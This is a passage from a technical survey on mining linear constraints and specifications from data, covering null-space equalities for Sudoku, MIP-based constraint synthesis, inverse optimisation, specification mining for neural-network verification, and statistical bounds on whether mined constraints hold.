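Any two solutions of the 243 equations for cells, rows and columns differ by a 9×9×9 array whose sums along every line are zero. The entries in the first 8×8×8 block of this array can take any values, and the zero sums then determine the rest. That leaves 8³ = 512 free choices among 729 variables, so 729 − 512 = 217 of the equations are independent.

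Most of the 81 box equations are redundant. For any one digit, the row equations imply that it appears three times in each horizontal band of three boxes, so the equation for the third box follows from the other two. The same is true of each vertical stack, so only 2 × 2 = 4 of the nine boxes contribute new equations. Within a box, the cell equations fix the total over all nine digits, so the ninth digit's equation follows from the other eight. The boxes therefore contribute 4 × 8 = 32 equations, which brings the total to 249. In *The linear system for Sudoku and a fractional completion threshold*, Dukes and Nimegeers (2023) prove the general formula for boxes of any size, including that no other equations are redundant.

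The solution space has dimension 729 − 249 = 480. It includes fractional solutions, such as the one that sets all 729 variables to 1/9, which the whole-number requirement removes. By the earlier count, at least 481 different grids are needed to eliminate every false equality. The 9,000 training grids evidently eliminated them all, since the null space had exactly 249 dimensions.

The training grids have to be correct. If one grid had a single wrong digit, it would violate six of the Sudoku equations, two each for the row, column and box. None of those six would appear in the null space, which would keep only combinations of them in which the errors cancel. In inequality mining, a wrong training answer can instead rule out a correct answer.

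*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) trains a small network on 100 solved grids and then solves all 1,000 of its test puzzles. Each has 17 given digits, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. The method needs fewer grids than the earlier 481 because it makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that every rule concerns two cells, and it gives its network the row and column of each cell, so the network can apply what it learns about one pair to similar pairs. Shuffling the cells would probably remove much of that advantage.

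The same paper reports that SATNet solves only about 86 per cent of the puzzles with 17 given digits. The original test puzzles were easier, with 36.2 given digits on average. The number of given digits does not affect equality mining, which uses only the completed grids. Once the rules are exact, an exact solver finds the right answer to any puzzle with a unique solution, though harder puzzles may take longer.

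Mined equations also have the advantage of being explicit. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* describes an attempt to extract logical rules from a trained SATNet. On 9×9 grids, the extraction produced hundreds of thousands of clauses, too many for a solver to handle. A verifier would have little use for rules in that form as properties to check.

### Extra variables for pairs of labels

The tagger's three labels satisfy no true equality, so the method has nothing to find. Meng and Chang get around this by adding variables that are not part of the answer, which they call latent variables. For each pair of labels they add four, one for each combination of values. For example, h(animal=0, dog=1) equals 1 when an answer includes "dog" but leaves out "animal". The rule "dog requires animal" then becomes an equality:

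h(animal=0, dog=1) = 0.

"Dog and cat exclude each other" becomes h(dog=1, cat=1) = 0 in the same way. The solver also needs to know how the new variables relate to the labels. Nobody has to mine this, because the practitioner can write it down in advance:

h(animal=1, dog=0) + h(animal=1, dog=1) = animal
h(animal=0, dog=1) + h(animal=1, dog=1) = dog
the four variables for the pair add up to 1.

When the labels are zeros and ones, these equations leave exactly one possible value for each extra variable. The algorithm can therefore fill in the extra variables for every training answer, add them to the matrix as columns and compute the null space as before.

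Each pair really adds only one new column, because the other three variables follow from it and the labels. The new column is h(animal=1, dog=1), which is the product animal × dog. This makes the method very similar to that of Sharma and colleagues, who also added products. The tagger's matrix now has seven columns: three labels, three products and the column of ones. Its four feasible answers are independent rows, so the null space has dimension 7 − 4 = 3. The three equalities are

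animal × dog = dog
animal × cat = cat
dog × cat = 0

and these are exactly the tagger's three rules.

A practitioner can find equalities of the form h = 0 without linear algebra. Such an equality is in the null space whenever the combination never occurs in the training answers, so the practitioner only needs to count how often each combination occurs and forbid those with a count of zero. The null space is still useful for equalities that involve several variables.

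The method forbids every combination missing from the data, even those that are merely rare rather than impossible. The extra columns can also add false equalities. With 96 labels and no true rules, the data must include at least 97 different answers before the null space without product columns contains only the zero vector. Adding a product column for each of the 4,560 pairs of labels raises that minimum to 4,657.

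Meng and Chang reduce the number of variables by creating them only for pairs of labels that occur together in training. This prevents some false rules, but it also loses true ones. The tagger's data never shows "dog" and "cat" together, so the pair would get no variables and the method would miss the rule that they exclude each other. The remaining equalities would still allow 111. One of the mined inequalities excludes that answer here, but other data might not provide such an inequality.

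Pair variables also work only if the rules can be written in terms of pairs. Suppose a form lets customers choose up to two of three options, which allows seven answers. With columns for the three labels, their three pairwise products and the constant one, these answers give seven independent rows, so the null space contains only the zero vector. The method then finds no rule, even when the data include every allowed answer. Adding a variable for the triple would solve the problem, but 96 labels have 142,880 triples. Someone has to decide in advance what kind of rule to look for, just as Sharma and colleagues have to limit the degree of their equations.

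### The medical-image experiment

Meng and Chang tested the extra variables on ImCLEF07A, the medical-image data from their experiment with predicted scores. Each image has 80 numerical features, and the 96 labels form a tree with three layers below the root. A feasible label set is a path from the root to a leaf. *TLMCM Network for Medical Image Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2023) uses X-rays from the 2009 edition of ImageCLEF and describes the same kind of tree, in which each label has only one parent.

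The base model is a small neural network that predicts each label independently. Outer+Latent combines Outer's inequalities with the pair variables and the equalities mined using those variables.

| Measure | Base model | Outer | Inner | Outer+Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.6% | 71.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Feasible label sets | 73.8% | 89.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of individual labels | 98.92% | 98.85% | 98.98% | 98.98% |

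(Meng and Chang's text puts Outer's gain in exact match at about 12 per cent, but their own figures show a gain of 8.7 points.)

The accuracy of individual labels barely changes because each image has only three of the 96 labels, so a model that predicted no labels would score 96.9 per cent. Exact match is more informative. When the base model's answer is feasible, the decoder keeps it, since no other answer has a higher score. The whole gain of 17.2 points therefore comes from the 26.2 per cent of images where the base model's answer was infeasible. Outer+Latent got about two thirds of those images entirely right. For the rest, it returned a valid but incorrect path.

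Outer+Latent also improved the base model that made no mistakes on the training data, where Outer alone could exclude nothing. The equalities depend only on the training labels, not on how well the model fits them. The two methods differed little with weak base models. Even when the base model's exact match was about 10 per cent, both raised it by more than 20 points.

Inner and Outer+Latent have identical results because each leaf belongs to exactly one path. This also means there are fewer than 96 feasible label sets, so the 10,000 training images provide more than 100 examples per set on average. Inner lists the paths seen in training and allows only those. Outer+Latent excludes the unseen paths too, because the null space contains an equality that fixes any leaf absent from training at 0. The two methods would allow the same answers with any amount of training data, so this experiment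 cannot show whether mined rules generalise to unseen label sets, which is the main reason to prefer rules to a list.

The extra variables may not even be necessary here. Meng and Chang report two kinds of mined equality. One says that each layer has exactly one label, and this needs no extra variables. The other says that a label never appears without its parent, which they express with pair variables. But when every label set is a complete path, each parent label equals the sum of its children:

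parent = child₁ + child₂ + …

If the parent is on the path, exactly one of its children is too; otherwise none are. This is a linear equality, so by Lemma 1 the plain null space must contain it. Together with the rule of one label in the top layer, these equalities allow exactly the complete paths. Meng and Chang do not report a run with plain equalities alone, so their results do not show how much the pair variables contributed.

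The tagger is different because a photo can have the label "animal" without "dog" or "cat" (100), so the equality "animal = dog + cat" fails. Its rules become equalities only with the pair variables. The same is true of any hierarchy in which a label set can stop before reaching a leaf. It is better to compute the plain null space first and add pair variables only if it misses rules of this kind, because the extra variables slow down decoding. On the medical images, the average time per image rose from 1.1 seconds with Outer to 7.1 seconds with Outer+Latent.

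## Choosing a mining method for the data at hand

Meng and Chang's methods require correct answers, and their method for mining inequalities also requires the scores under which each answer was best. A practitioner may instead have answers an expert marked as allowed or forbidden, a log of decisions that kept a known objective function low, or only a record of a system's inputs and outputs. These kinds of data require different optimisation problems, and some don't require an integer program.

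### Answers marked allowed or forbidden

When the data include both allowed and forbidden answers, mining means finding a few linear inequalities such that every allowed answer satisfies all of them and every forbidden answer breaks at least one. In *Automatic synthesis of constraints from examples using mixed integer linear programming*, Pawlak and Krawiec (2017) let a solver choose the coefficients. Their method guarantees that the constraints separate the examples, uses as few terms as possible, and can include quadratic and trigonometric terms. They applied it to a real process for making concrete and report that the constraints were readable and reflected the process well enough to simulate it.

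Schede, Kolb and Teso, in *Learning Linear Programs from Data*, use a simpler version of this MIP in an algorithm called INCALP. In decoding, the coefficients are constants and the answer is unknown. Here the examples are constants and the coefficients are unknown. For a given number of inequalities, m, the program requires:

for every allowed answer x and every inequality j: aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ
for every forbidden answer x and at least one inequality j: aⱼ·x ≥ bⱼ + ε.

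The small margin ε stands in for "strictly greater", which a MIP cannot express. To express "at least one", the program has a 0-or-1 variable vⱼ for each pair of a forbidden answer and an inequality. The second requirement then becomes

aⱼ·x ≥ bⱼ + ε − M(1 − vⱼ),

where M is a very large number and the v's of each forbidden answer must add up to at least 1. If vⱼ is 1, inequality j has to reject the answer. If vⱼ is 0, the right-hand side is so low that any coefficients will do. A further 0-or-1 variable for each coefficient and each bound records whether it differs from zero, and the objective is to minimise how many do.

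For the tagger, with all eight answers as data (four allowed and four forbidden) and m = 1, the bound b cannot be negative, because 000 is allowed. The coefficients of dog and cat must both exceed b, because 010 and 001 are forbidden. The coefficient of animal must then be negative, because 110 would otherwise break the inequality. So all three coefficients are non-zero, b can be zero, and one of the optimal solutions is dog + cat ≤ animal. This is the compact form of the rules, which the outer-set method never produced.

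This inequality scores the same under the objective as 0.7·dog + 0.5·cat ≤ 0.9·animal, which allows the same four answers and has the same number of terms. Pawlak and Krawiec's objective also includes a term that pulls non-zero coefficients towards 1, which favours the plainer version. Schede and colleagues dropped that term because it made no difference in their experiments. A practitioner who has to show the rules to an expert may want to restore it.

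### Why the program slows down

Every forbidden example adds m yes-or-no variables, one for each inequality being learned. With three inequalities and 20 forbidden examples, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways to pick which inequality rejects which example. Allowed examples add much less work, since they add inequalities to the integer program but no such choices.

The relaxation gives the solver almost no help. If m is 2 or more, setting every v to 1/m and every coefficient to zero meets all the requirements with an objective value of zero. The solver's first lower bound is therefore zero, and it has to start splitting the problem into cases.

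Pawlak and Krawiec's method has trouble with larger data sets, which Schede and colleagues attribute to its encoding all the examples at once. INCALP starts with 20 examples, solves that small program and tests the result on the rest. It then adds one misclassified example and solves again, repeating until none are misclassified. The final constraints therefore fit the whole data set, even though the program may have contained only a small part of it. To choose which example to add, INCALP fits a decision tree to all the data in advance and prefers examples close to the tree's estimate of the boundary. It also starts with m = 1 and raises m only when no solution exists, so it finds the fewest inequalities that fit.

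### Wrong labels and missing near misses

Both methods assume that every label is correct. It would be convenient if a wrong label made the program infeasible, but with zeros and ones it usually doesn't, because linear inequalities can describe any set of such answers. Suppose an annotator marks 100 as forbidden after seeing a photo of a bird. No single inequality now separates the examples, so INCALP raises m to 2 and returns dog + cat ≤ animal together with animal ≤ dog + cat. The second inequality means that every animal is a dog or a cat. The only visible symptom is the extra inequality. (If the same answer appears once as allowed and once as forbidden, no value of m works, and the search loop as published never ends.)

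Forbidden examples are also hard to obtain. A hospital keeps the rosters it used and has little reason to keep the ones it couldn't use. *Acquiring Integer Programs from Data* (2019) therefore learns integer programs from working solutions alone. INCALP's objective wouldn't work for this because, without forbidden examples, setting every coefficient to zero minimizes it and allows everything.

Generating forbidden answers at random works poorly. A tree on seven nodes has six edges, but only 2.6 per cent of the subsets of the 21 possible edges have that many. A learner could therefore reject nearly every random non-tree by counting its edges, without learning that trees cannot contain cycles. Near misses, such as a tree with one edge moved to form a cycle, are far more informative.

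Solved examples with exact scores can supply forbidden examples, since a MIP can use each answer that the outer set excludes as one. The tagger's three solved examples settle every answer except 000 and 100. From the other six answers, the program again finds that all three coefficients must be non-zero and that b can be zero. Its optimal solutions allow exactly the tagger's four feasible answers, including 000 and 100, which never occurred. The data leave those two undecided, so the preference for few terms determines that they are allowed. This is correct here, but the preference is a guess and could just as well be wrong.

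### Constraints that carry over to other sizes

A constraint mined from problems of one size may not hold for other sizes. For example, the constraint that a tree has six edges holds only for trees on seven nodes. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) addresses this by mining from problems of several sizes at once.

His tool tests a library of 50 ready-made constraints, such as "these values are all different" or "these values have a given sum", instead of solving for coefficients. It applies each constraint to natural groups of variables, such as each row of a table, each column, or each pair of rows. A constraint passes if every allowed example satisfies it and at least one forbidden example violates it. The tool then keeps only the constraints that pass at every size and looks for formulas that give the numbers in them.

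Simonis illustrates this with block designs, which arrange v objects in blocks of k so that every two objects share exactly λ blocks. A table of zeros and ones, with a row for each object and a column for each block, records which objects are in which blocks. With λ = 2, v = 6 and k = 3, the table has 10 columns and every row adds up to 5. With λ = 1, v = 7 and k = 3, it has 7 columns and every row adds up to 3. The tool combines the inputs in ever longer formulas until one fits all the sizes:

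columns = λ·v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1))
row sum = λ(v − 1) / (k − 1).

In the same way, six edges on seven nodes and seven edges on eight nodes would suggest n − 1.

The block-design model also contains two rules that require the rows and the columns to be in dictionary order. The program that generated the examples listed only ordered tables, presumably to avoid repeating the same design, and the tool found that pattern. Order is not part of the definition of a block design, so swapping two rows of a valid design gives another valid design, which this model rejects. The two rules help someone who wants to find one solution quickly, but they are wrong as properties to verify, because a network that produced a correct design in a different order would fail.

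On a benchmark of 15 puzzles, the learned models classified every example and test case correctly, and the whole run took ten minutes on one laptop core. One puzzle is a variant of n-queens in which pieces also attack along repeated knight's moves. The library has no pattern for that rule, so the model lacks it, but the model still classified all the test cases correctly because none depended on the rule. The problem showed up only when Simonis used the model to generate new boards, most of which were invalid. Perfect accuracy on labelled tests is therefore weak evidence that a set of mined constraints is complete.

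### Decisions made under one known objective

Inverse optimisation starts from decisions instead of labels. It uses the same principle as the outer-set method, which is inadequate when all the decisions share one objective, when some are slightly suboptimal, or when the practitioner wants a short list of constraints.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, consider one cost vector c and a set of feasible observed decisions. Let x⁰ be the observation that minimizes cᵀx. They look for constraints Ax ≥ b that every observation satisfies and under which x⁰ is optimal.

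Optimality is a statement about all feasible points, so the program needs a compact way to state it. Linear programming offers one. Suppose there are non-negative weights y, one for each constraint, such that

Aᵀy = c and b·y = c·x⁰.

Then every feasible x costs c·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b = c·x⁰, so nothing feasible is cheaper than x⁰.

In ordinary linear programming A is known, and these equations are linear in y. Here A and y are both unknown and the equations multiply them together, which makes the problem non-convex. The simplest case has one coefficient a and one weight y with a·y = 1. Both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) satisfy this equation, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives 1.5625. A solver that moves in small improving steps can't follow a straight line between two such solutions, and it may stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In one of Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's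 tests, with only 19 observations in two dimensions, a general non-linear solver failed to find the best solution for most versions of the problem.

Adding the inequality c·x ≥ c·x⁰ to the constraints removes the products of weights and coefficients. A weight of 1 on this inequality and 0 on all the others proves that x⁰ is optimal, whatever the others are. Each remaining constraint then only has to hold for all the observations and have at least one nonzero coefficient.

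The remaining problem is easy to solve but barely restricts the answer. Any region defined by linear constraints fits the data if it contains the convex hull of the observations and all its points satisfy c·x ≥ c·x⁰. As before, the hull is the inner set and the inequality defines the outer set, now with a single score vector. Infinitely many regions lie between the two, so the user has to choose a measure to rank them. One option is to favor constraints that are as close to the observations as possible, but this returned the same line four times in one small test and six times in the other. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh get better-looking regions from a measure that spreads the constraints around the data.

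Anyone who reuses their set-up should check how it rules out all-zero coefficients. In the tests, the coefficients of each constraint must add up to 1 or −1. The coefficients of dog − animal ≤ 0 add up to 0, and rescaling doesn't change that, so this version cannot find "dog requires animal".

Their largest test uses 100 days of food intake data covering 26 foods, with eight nutritional limits already known. When the program maximised protein under only those limits, it recommended more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage. Adding 30 mined constraints made the recommended diet more varied and reduced its average distance from the recorded days (the sum of the differences over all foods) from 30.5 to 15.2. When the goal was to minimise sodium, the distance fell from 19.0 to 14.5.

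Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh conclude that the new diets are more palatable. However, they had chosen the constraints to lie close to those same 100 days, so the shorter distance is largely a result of the fitting, and no dieter rated the meals. The added inequality also prevents the recommended diet from containing more protein than the highest-protein recorded day. The data come from a national nutrition survey, and few respondents are likely to have been maximising protein. If the decision-maker was pursuing some other goal, the method excludes acceptable answers.

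### Noisy decisions and changing objectives

Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, allow the costs to change from one observation to the next and the decisions to be slightly wrong. They describe the feasible region as a distorted copy of a simple known set, such as a box:

x = A(s)z + b(s), with z in the known set,

where s stands for the conditions at the time, such as prices and demand. Training chooses A and b so that the observed decisions have to move as little as possible to become feasible and optimal. Ren and colleagues call this distance the predictability loss, and it is zero only if the learned region explains every observation exactly. Each observation has its own unknown z, which A multiplies, so this training problem is non-convex too.

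They tested the method on a small power system with three plants, five regions and five transmission lines. The data record how much each plant produced under varying costs and demands, but not the flows along the lines. They used 100 observations for training and 200 for testing. In the first test, they gave the learner the costs but none of the constraints.

| Method, in its best setting | Predictability loss on test data | Training time |
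|---|---|---|
| Alternating between A and the z's, with smoothing | 1.50 | 754 s |
| Learning a quadratic cost and no constraints | 2.58 | 2.5 s |
| Convex version, in which A can only rescale the known set | 3.36 | 0.3 s |
| Commercial non-convex solver | 3.36 | 1,800 s (time limit) |

Although Ren and colleagues write that learning a quadratic cost is significantly inferior to the other methods, on this measure it is inferior only to their alternating algorithm, and only when that algorithm has a rich enough known set. With the smallest known set, the alternating algorithm's loss was at least 3.20.

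In the second test, the learner was given the capacities and demand locations and had to determine which of ten possible transmission lines exist. Restricting the entries of A to whole numbers turns this into a MIP, because a product with a 0-or-1 variable can be rewritten as linear inequalities. The number of 0-or-1 variables doesn't grow with the data, an advantage over INCALP. The solver took 23.5 seconds, while Ren and colleagues estimate that trying all 1,024 networks would take about 45 minutes.

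The recovered network fit all the training data with zero loss, but it has four lines and the real network has five. A line can be detected from this data only if removing it would have changed what some plant produced. A practitioner could use the recovered network to predict production under similar conditions, but a property inferred from it, such as "no power flows directly between these two regions", could be false of the real network.

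### Rules that link inputs to outputs

Most of the methods so far describe which outputs are allowed for any input, but a property also needs an input region. For "dog requires animal", the practitioner can choose any region, since the rule holds for every photo. Many useful rules hold only under some condition, like the collision-avoidance rule about an aircraft straight ahead. Three further methods are included here because they mine such conditions, which form the "if" part of a property. They are not ILP methods and do not produce constraints like those in the earlier sections.

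AutoSpec, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses decision trees. Each step in a tree compares one input with a threshold, so the path to a leaf gives lower and upper limits that together form a box. For example, a network might pick the quality of a video stream from the seconds of video already loaded and the recent download speed. A tree might check whether more than 10 seconds are loaded and then whether the speed exceeds 5 megabits per second. If medium or high quality was right in all the recorded cases that meet both conditions, the candidate property is that the network never picks low quality in that box. Verifiers accept boxes directly. In tests on four applications, AutoSpec's properties did better than human-written ones and those from two simpler automatic methods, on measures of accuracy and coverage that the same paper proposed. The weakness is that a box also covers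 the inputs between recorded cases, where the right answer may change.

If the network replaces an older algorithm, that algorithm can fill in some of the gaps. SpecTRA, by Chaudhary and colleagues, also from 2024, treats such reference algorithms as stand-ins for correct behaviour. It groups situations in which the references behave alike and turns each group into a property, which is that the network's output should stay within the range of the references' outputs for inputs in that region. Chaudhary and colleagues generated properties for video streaming and for congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, and used them to find previously unknown weaknesses in leading models. But engineers usually replace an algorithm because they want something better. A network that departs from the reference may be making a mistake or an improvement, and the property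 treats both as violations.

The third method, from *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, uses the activations of the network's neurons. Geng and colleagues record which ReLU neurons are active for nearly all the training examples of a class and which are inactive for nearly all of them. These neurons form the class's activation pattern, and the other neurons can be in either state. The property to verify is that every input that produces the pattern receives the class's label. For the tagger, one could check whether every photo that produces the "dog" pattern also gets the label "animal".

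An activation pattern makes verification easier because it fixes which side of zero each of its neurons is on. If a pattern fixes 15 of 20 unstable neurons, at most 32 of more than a million combinations remain. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues verified large regions with patterns that still covered 84 per cent of the data. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the patterns let them verify regions with a bound ten times larger than before.

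The other 16 per cent of the digits produce no such pattern, so the proofs don't apply to them. The pattern also comes from the network being tested. If the tagger has learned to recognise dogs by the grass around them, neurons that respond to grass will be part of the "dog" pattern, and a proof about that pattern won't reveal the mistake. Retraining changes the neurons, so each new version of the network needs its own patterns.

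### Learning constraints by gradient descent

Another method treats the coefficients of the constraints as weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the data, as SATNet does with its logical clauses. This method handles large data sets, tolerates some wrong labels, and can train the constraints together with the rest of a model. However, it doesn't guarantee that the learned constraints fit the examples, let alone match the true rule.

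*Learning Constraints for Structured Prediction Using Rectifier Networks* (2020) shows that solutions obeying learned constraints can still violate more than a quarter of the true ones. In its experiment, a small ReLU network was trained to tell feasible answers from infeasible ones for random integer programs with known constraints, then converted into linear inequalities. The conversion works because a sum of ReLU outputs equals the largest sum that any subset of their inputs can give, so the outputs add up to at most 1 exactly when the inputs in every subset do. The conversion is exact, but ten neurons yield 1,023 inequalities, which are hard to read. Solutions that obeyed the learned constraints satisfied between 69.8 and 74.4 per cent of the original ones, compared with 55.3 per cent for solutions found without any constraints.

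Gradient descent can also stop at a poor solution. Ren and colleagues ran plain gradient descent on noiseless data for which zero loss was possible, and it stopped at an average predictability loss of 1.90. Their smoothed version reached about 0.0003. *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* addresses the possibilities that a step may produce constraints that no answer satisfies and that a problem may have several optimal decisions, so that the prediction is not unique.

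An optimiser makes the remaining errors in learned constraints more harmful. If a constraint wrongly allows one answer in a thousand, a random answer will rarely expose the error, but a decoder will return the wrongly allowed answer whenever it scores highest. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that optimal solutions under learned constraints often violate the true ones, and proposes a method with probabilistic guarantees of feasibility.

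### From data to method

| Data at hand | Method | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answers with their exact scores | Outer set (Meng and Chang) | One inequality per example | Forbidden answers remain when examples are few |
| Correct answers only | Null space (Meng and Chang) | Equalities | False equalities when there are few different answers |
| Answers marked allowed or forbidden | MIP (Pawlak and Krawiec; Schede and colleagues) | A few readable inequalities | Wrong labels; no near misses |
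| The same, for problems of several sizes | Library of constraints (Simonis) | Constraints with formulas for any size | Rules outside the library; habits of the data generator |
| Feasible decisions under one known objective | Inverse optimisation (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh) | A region between the inner and outer sets | The decision-maker had another goal |
| Imperfect decisions under changing known objectives | Inverse optimisation (Ren and colleagues) | A region or a network structure | Several regions explain the data equally well |
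| Inputs with their correct outputs | Decision-tree boxes (AutoSpec) | Input box and output range | The right answer changes inside a box |
| An older algorithm for the same task | Grouped reference behaviour (SpecTRA) | Input region and output range | Improvements count as violations |
| A trained network and labelled inputs | Activation patterns | Condition on the network's neurons | The pattern contains the network's own mistakes |
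| Large or noisy data, where approximate rules will do | Gradient descent | Approximate constraints | The optimiser finds the errors |

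## Testing whether a mined constraint is true

A set of mined constraints can be wrong in two ways. It can rule out valid answers. For example, the constraint "every photo shows an animal" rules out the correct labels for a photo of an empty beach. The set can also miss a real constraint and so allow invalid answers.

| Mining step, with correct labels | Can it forbid valid answers? | Can it miss a real constraint? |
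|---|---|---|
| Outer set, exact scores | No | Yes |
| Outer set, model's scores with slack | Yes | Yes |
| Inner set, answers of zeros and ones | Yes, every unseen one | No |
| Null space | Yes | Only if the rule is not a linear equality |
| Null space with pair variables | Yes | Yes, if the pair has no variables or the rule needs three labels |
| MIP on allowed and forbidden answers | Yes | Yes |
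| Decision-tree boxes | Yes | Yes |

Finding a false constraint and finding a missing one require different test data. A new valid answer that breaks a mined constraint proves that constraint false. Valid answers can't reveal a missing constraint, though, because they satisfy all the real ones. To find a missing constraint, a practitioner has to generate answers that the mined constraints allow and ask someone who can recognise a valid answer to check them.

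The best answers to check are the decoder's own, since those are the ones people will use. Meng and Chang could check them automatically in the spanning-tree experiment. With 20,000 training examples, missing constraints caused an error on 41 of the 500 test graphs, or about 8 per cent, give or take two or three percentage points.

### What Lemma 2 proves

Meng and Chang's Lemma 2 limits the risk from false equalities without needing test data. An equality mined from M examples fails on the best answer to a random new query with probability below 1/(eM), where e is about 2.718. For the 9,000 Sudoku grids, that bound is 0.004 per cent, or about one grid in 24,000.

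In the proof, p is the probability that a random answer satisfies a given equality. All M training answers satisfy it with probability pᴹ, and the next answer breaks it with probability 1 − p. The probability of both is pᴹ(1 − p), which is largest at p = M/(M + 1) and is always below 1/(eM).

The algebra is right, but pᴹ(1 − p) is the probability, before seeing any data, that the equality will hold for M examples and then fail on the next. Once the equality has held for M examples, the relevant probability is that it fails on the next one, which is 1 − p and can be large. If an equality holds only half the time, 1 − p is 1/2, and pᴹ(1 − p) is tiny only because such an equality almost never holds for M examples in a row.

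The proof also assumes that the equality is fixed in advance, but mining chooses equalities after seeing the data and keeps exactly those that hold for every training example. The tagger gives a counterexample to the lemma. Suppose its four feasible answers are equally likely and the only training example is 110. The equality 4·animal + 2·dog + cat = 6 holds for 110, so it is in the null space, but 000, 100 and 101 all break it. It therefore fails 75 per cent of the time, which exceeds Lemma 2's limit of 37 per cent for M = 1.

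### A bound for all the equalities together

A counting argument gives a correct bound. We assume that the M training answers and one new answer are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. We then leave out each answer in turn and mine equalities from the other M. The omitted answer breaks at least one of these equalities exactly when it lies outside the span of the others, meaning that no weighted sum of them, with weights adding up to 1, equals it.

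Only a limited number of answers can lie outside the span of the rest. Add a 1 to the end of each answer, as in the null-space matrix. The answers outside the span of the rest are then linearly independent. If the possible answers span D dimensions, the extended lists span D + 1, so there can be at most D + 1 such answers. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the M + 1 in the list, so

probability that a new answer breaks any mined equality ≤ (D + 1)/(M + 1).

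This is an average over possible training sets and covers all the mined equalities at once. For Sudoku, where D is 480, the bound is 481/9,001, or 5.3 per cent, which is about 1,300 times the figure from Lemma 2.

Most of that difference is real. Imagine one very common answer and 480 rare ones, all linearly independent once extended, with each rare answer having probability 1/9,001. Any given rare answer is absent from 9,000 training examples with probability 37 per cent, and an absent one breaks a mined equality when it finally appears. The average failure rate is then 2 per cent, which is 480 times Lemma 2's limit. (The equalities that Meng and Chang actually mined for Sudoku never fail, but only someone who already knows the rules can check that.)

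A practitioner who doesn't know D can estimate the failure rate from the training data by counting the answers that lie outside the span of the others and dividing by M. Of the tagger's three answers, 110, 101 and 110, only 101 lies outside the span of the others, so the estimate is one third.

*Solving Linear and Integer Programs Faster Using Data* proves a bound that holds for the particular training set at hand, with a chosen level of confidence. Its algorithm starts from one feasible answer and builds the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains every best answer observed. The mined equalities define the same space. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new example has a best answer outside it is at most

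(4/n)(6T + ln(e/δ)),

where n is the number of examples and T is the number that enlarged the space when they arrived. The proof uses the fact that those T examples determine the space by themselves. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so their agreement with it is evidence, much as a test set's would be.

| Data | Examples | D | Lemma 2 | Average bound | 2026 theorem, 95% confidence |
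|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning trees, seven nodes | 10,000 | 20 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Medical images | 10,000 | at most 94 | 0.004% | at most 0.95% | at most 23% |
| Sudoku | 9,000 | 480 | 0.004% | 5.3% | over 100% |

The theorem gives no information for Sudoku, where a limit of 5 per cent would require about 231,000 grids. It gives a more useful limit for the medical images because they have fewer than 96 different label sets, which can span at most 94 dimensions no matter how many pair variables the practitioner adds.

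### Testing on fresh answers

A held-out test usually gives a tighter limit, and D doesn't affect it. If a constraint fails with probability p, then 1,000 fresh valid answers all satisfy it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. Zero violations in 1,000 fresh cases therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, with zero violations in n cases, the limit is close to 3/n.

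Meng and Chang's Sudoku results already include such a test. Their solver returns only grids that satisfy every mined equality, and it found the correct grid for all 1,000 test puzzles, so all 1,000 correct grids satisfy the equalities. This lowers the limit from 5.3 to 0.3 per cent. Reaching the 0.004 per cent of Lemma 2 would take about 73,000 fresh grids without a violation.

The test answers must not be used to mine the constraints or to choose which to keep. Testing many constraints separately also requires a correction, because each test at 95 per cent confidence has up to a 5 per cent chance of giving a limit that is too low. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of constraints tested, including those later discarded. With 100 constraints and no violations in 1,000 cases, the limit for each rises from 0.3 to 0.76 per cent. Counting the answers that break at least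 one constraint, as the Sudoku test does, needs no correction.

For a rule with a condition, the relevant sample size is the number of examples that meet the condition. "Dog requires animal", for instance, can fail only on photos of dogs. If 10 of the 1,000 test photos show a dog and none breaks the rule, the failure rate over all photos is below 0.3 per cent, but the rate among dog photos could still be as high as 26 per cent.

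A single valid answer that breaks a constraint shows that it is false as a universal rule, though it may still almost always hold. One violation in 1,000 cases gives an upper confidence limit of about 0.5 per cent on the violation rate. A decoder might still benefit from such a constraint, since the errors it prevents may outweigh the rare mistakes it causes. Verification is stricter because it also covers the rare inputs. A rule that fails on one photo in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test on 1,000 photos.

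### AutoSpec's certificate

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, attach a statistical certificate to every rule, that is, to every input box and its allowed output. They count an error whenever an input falls in the rule's box but its recorded output isn't the allowed one. They then divide the errors by N, the size of the whole data set, and subtract the result from 1 to get the rule's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives a safety margin of

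√(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With 50,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.547 per cent. A rule that is 97 per cent accurate on the data would therefore be certified as at least 96.45 per cent accurate.

Jin and colleagues compute this accuracy on the same data that produced the rule, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a rule chosen independently of the data. A tree that splits until each leaf holds one sample makes no errors on its training data, so all its rules would receive nearly perfect certificates.

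Dividing by N causes a separate problem that fresh data would not solve. A rule can fail only on inputs inside its box, so if the box contains 0.5 per cent of all inputs, the rule's accuracy is at least 99.5 per cent even if every output in the box breaks it. After subtracting the margin, we would still certify the rule at nearly 99 per cent.

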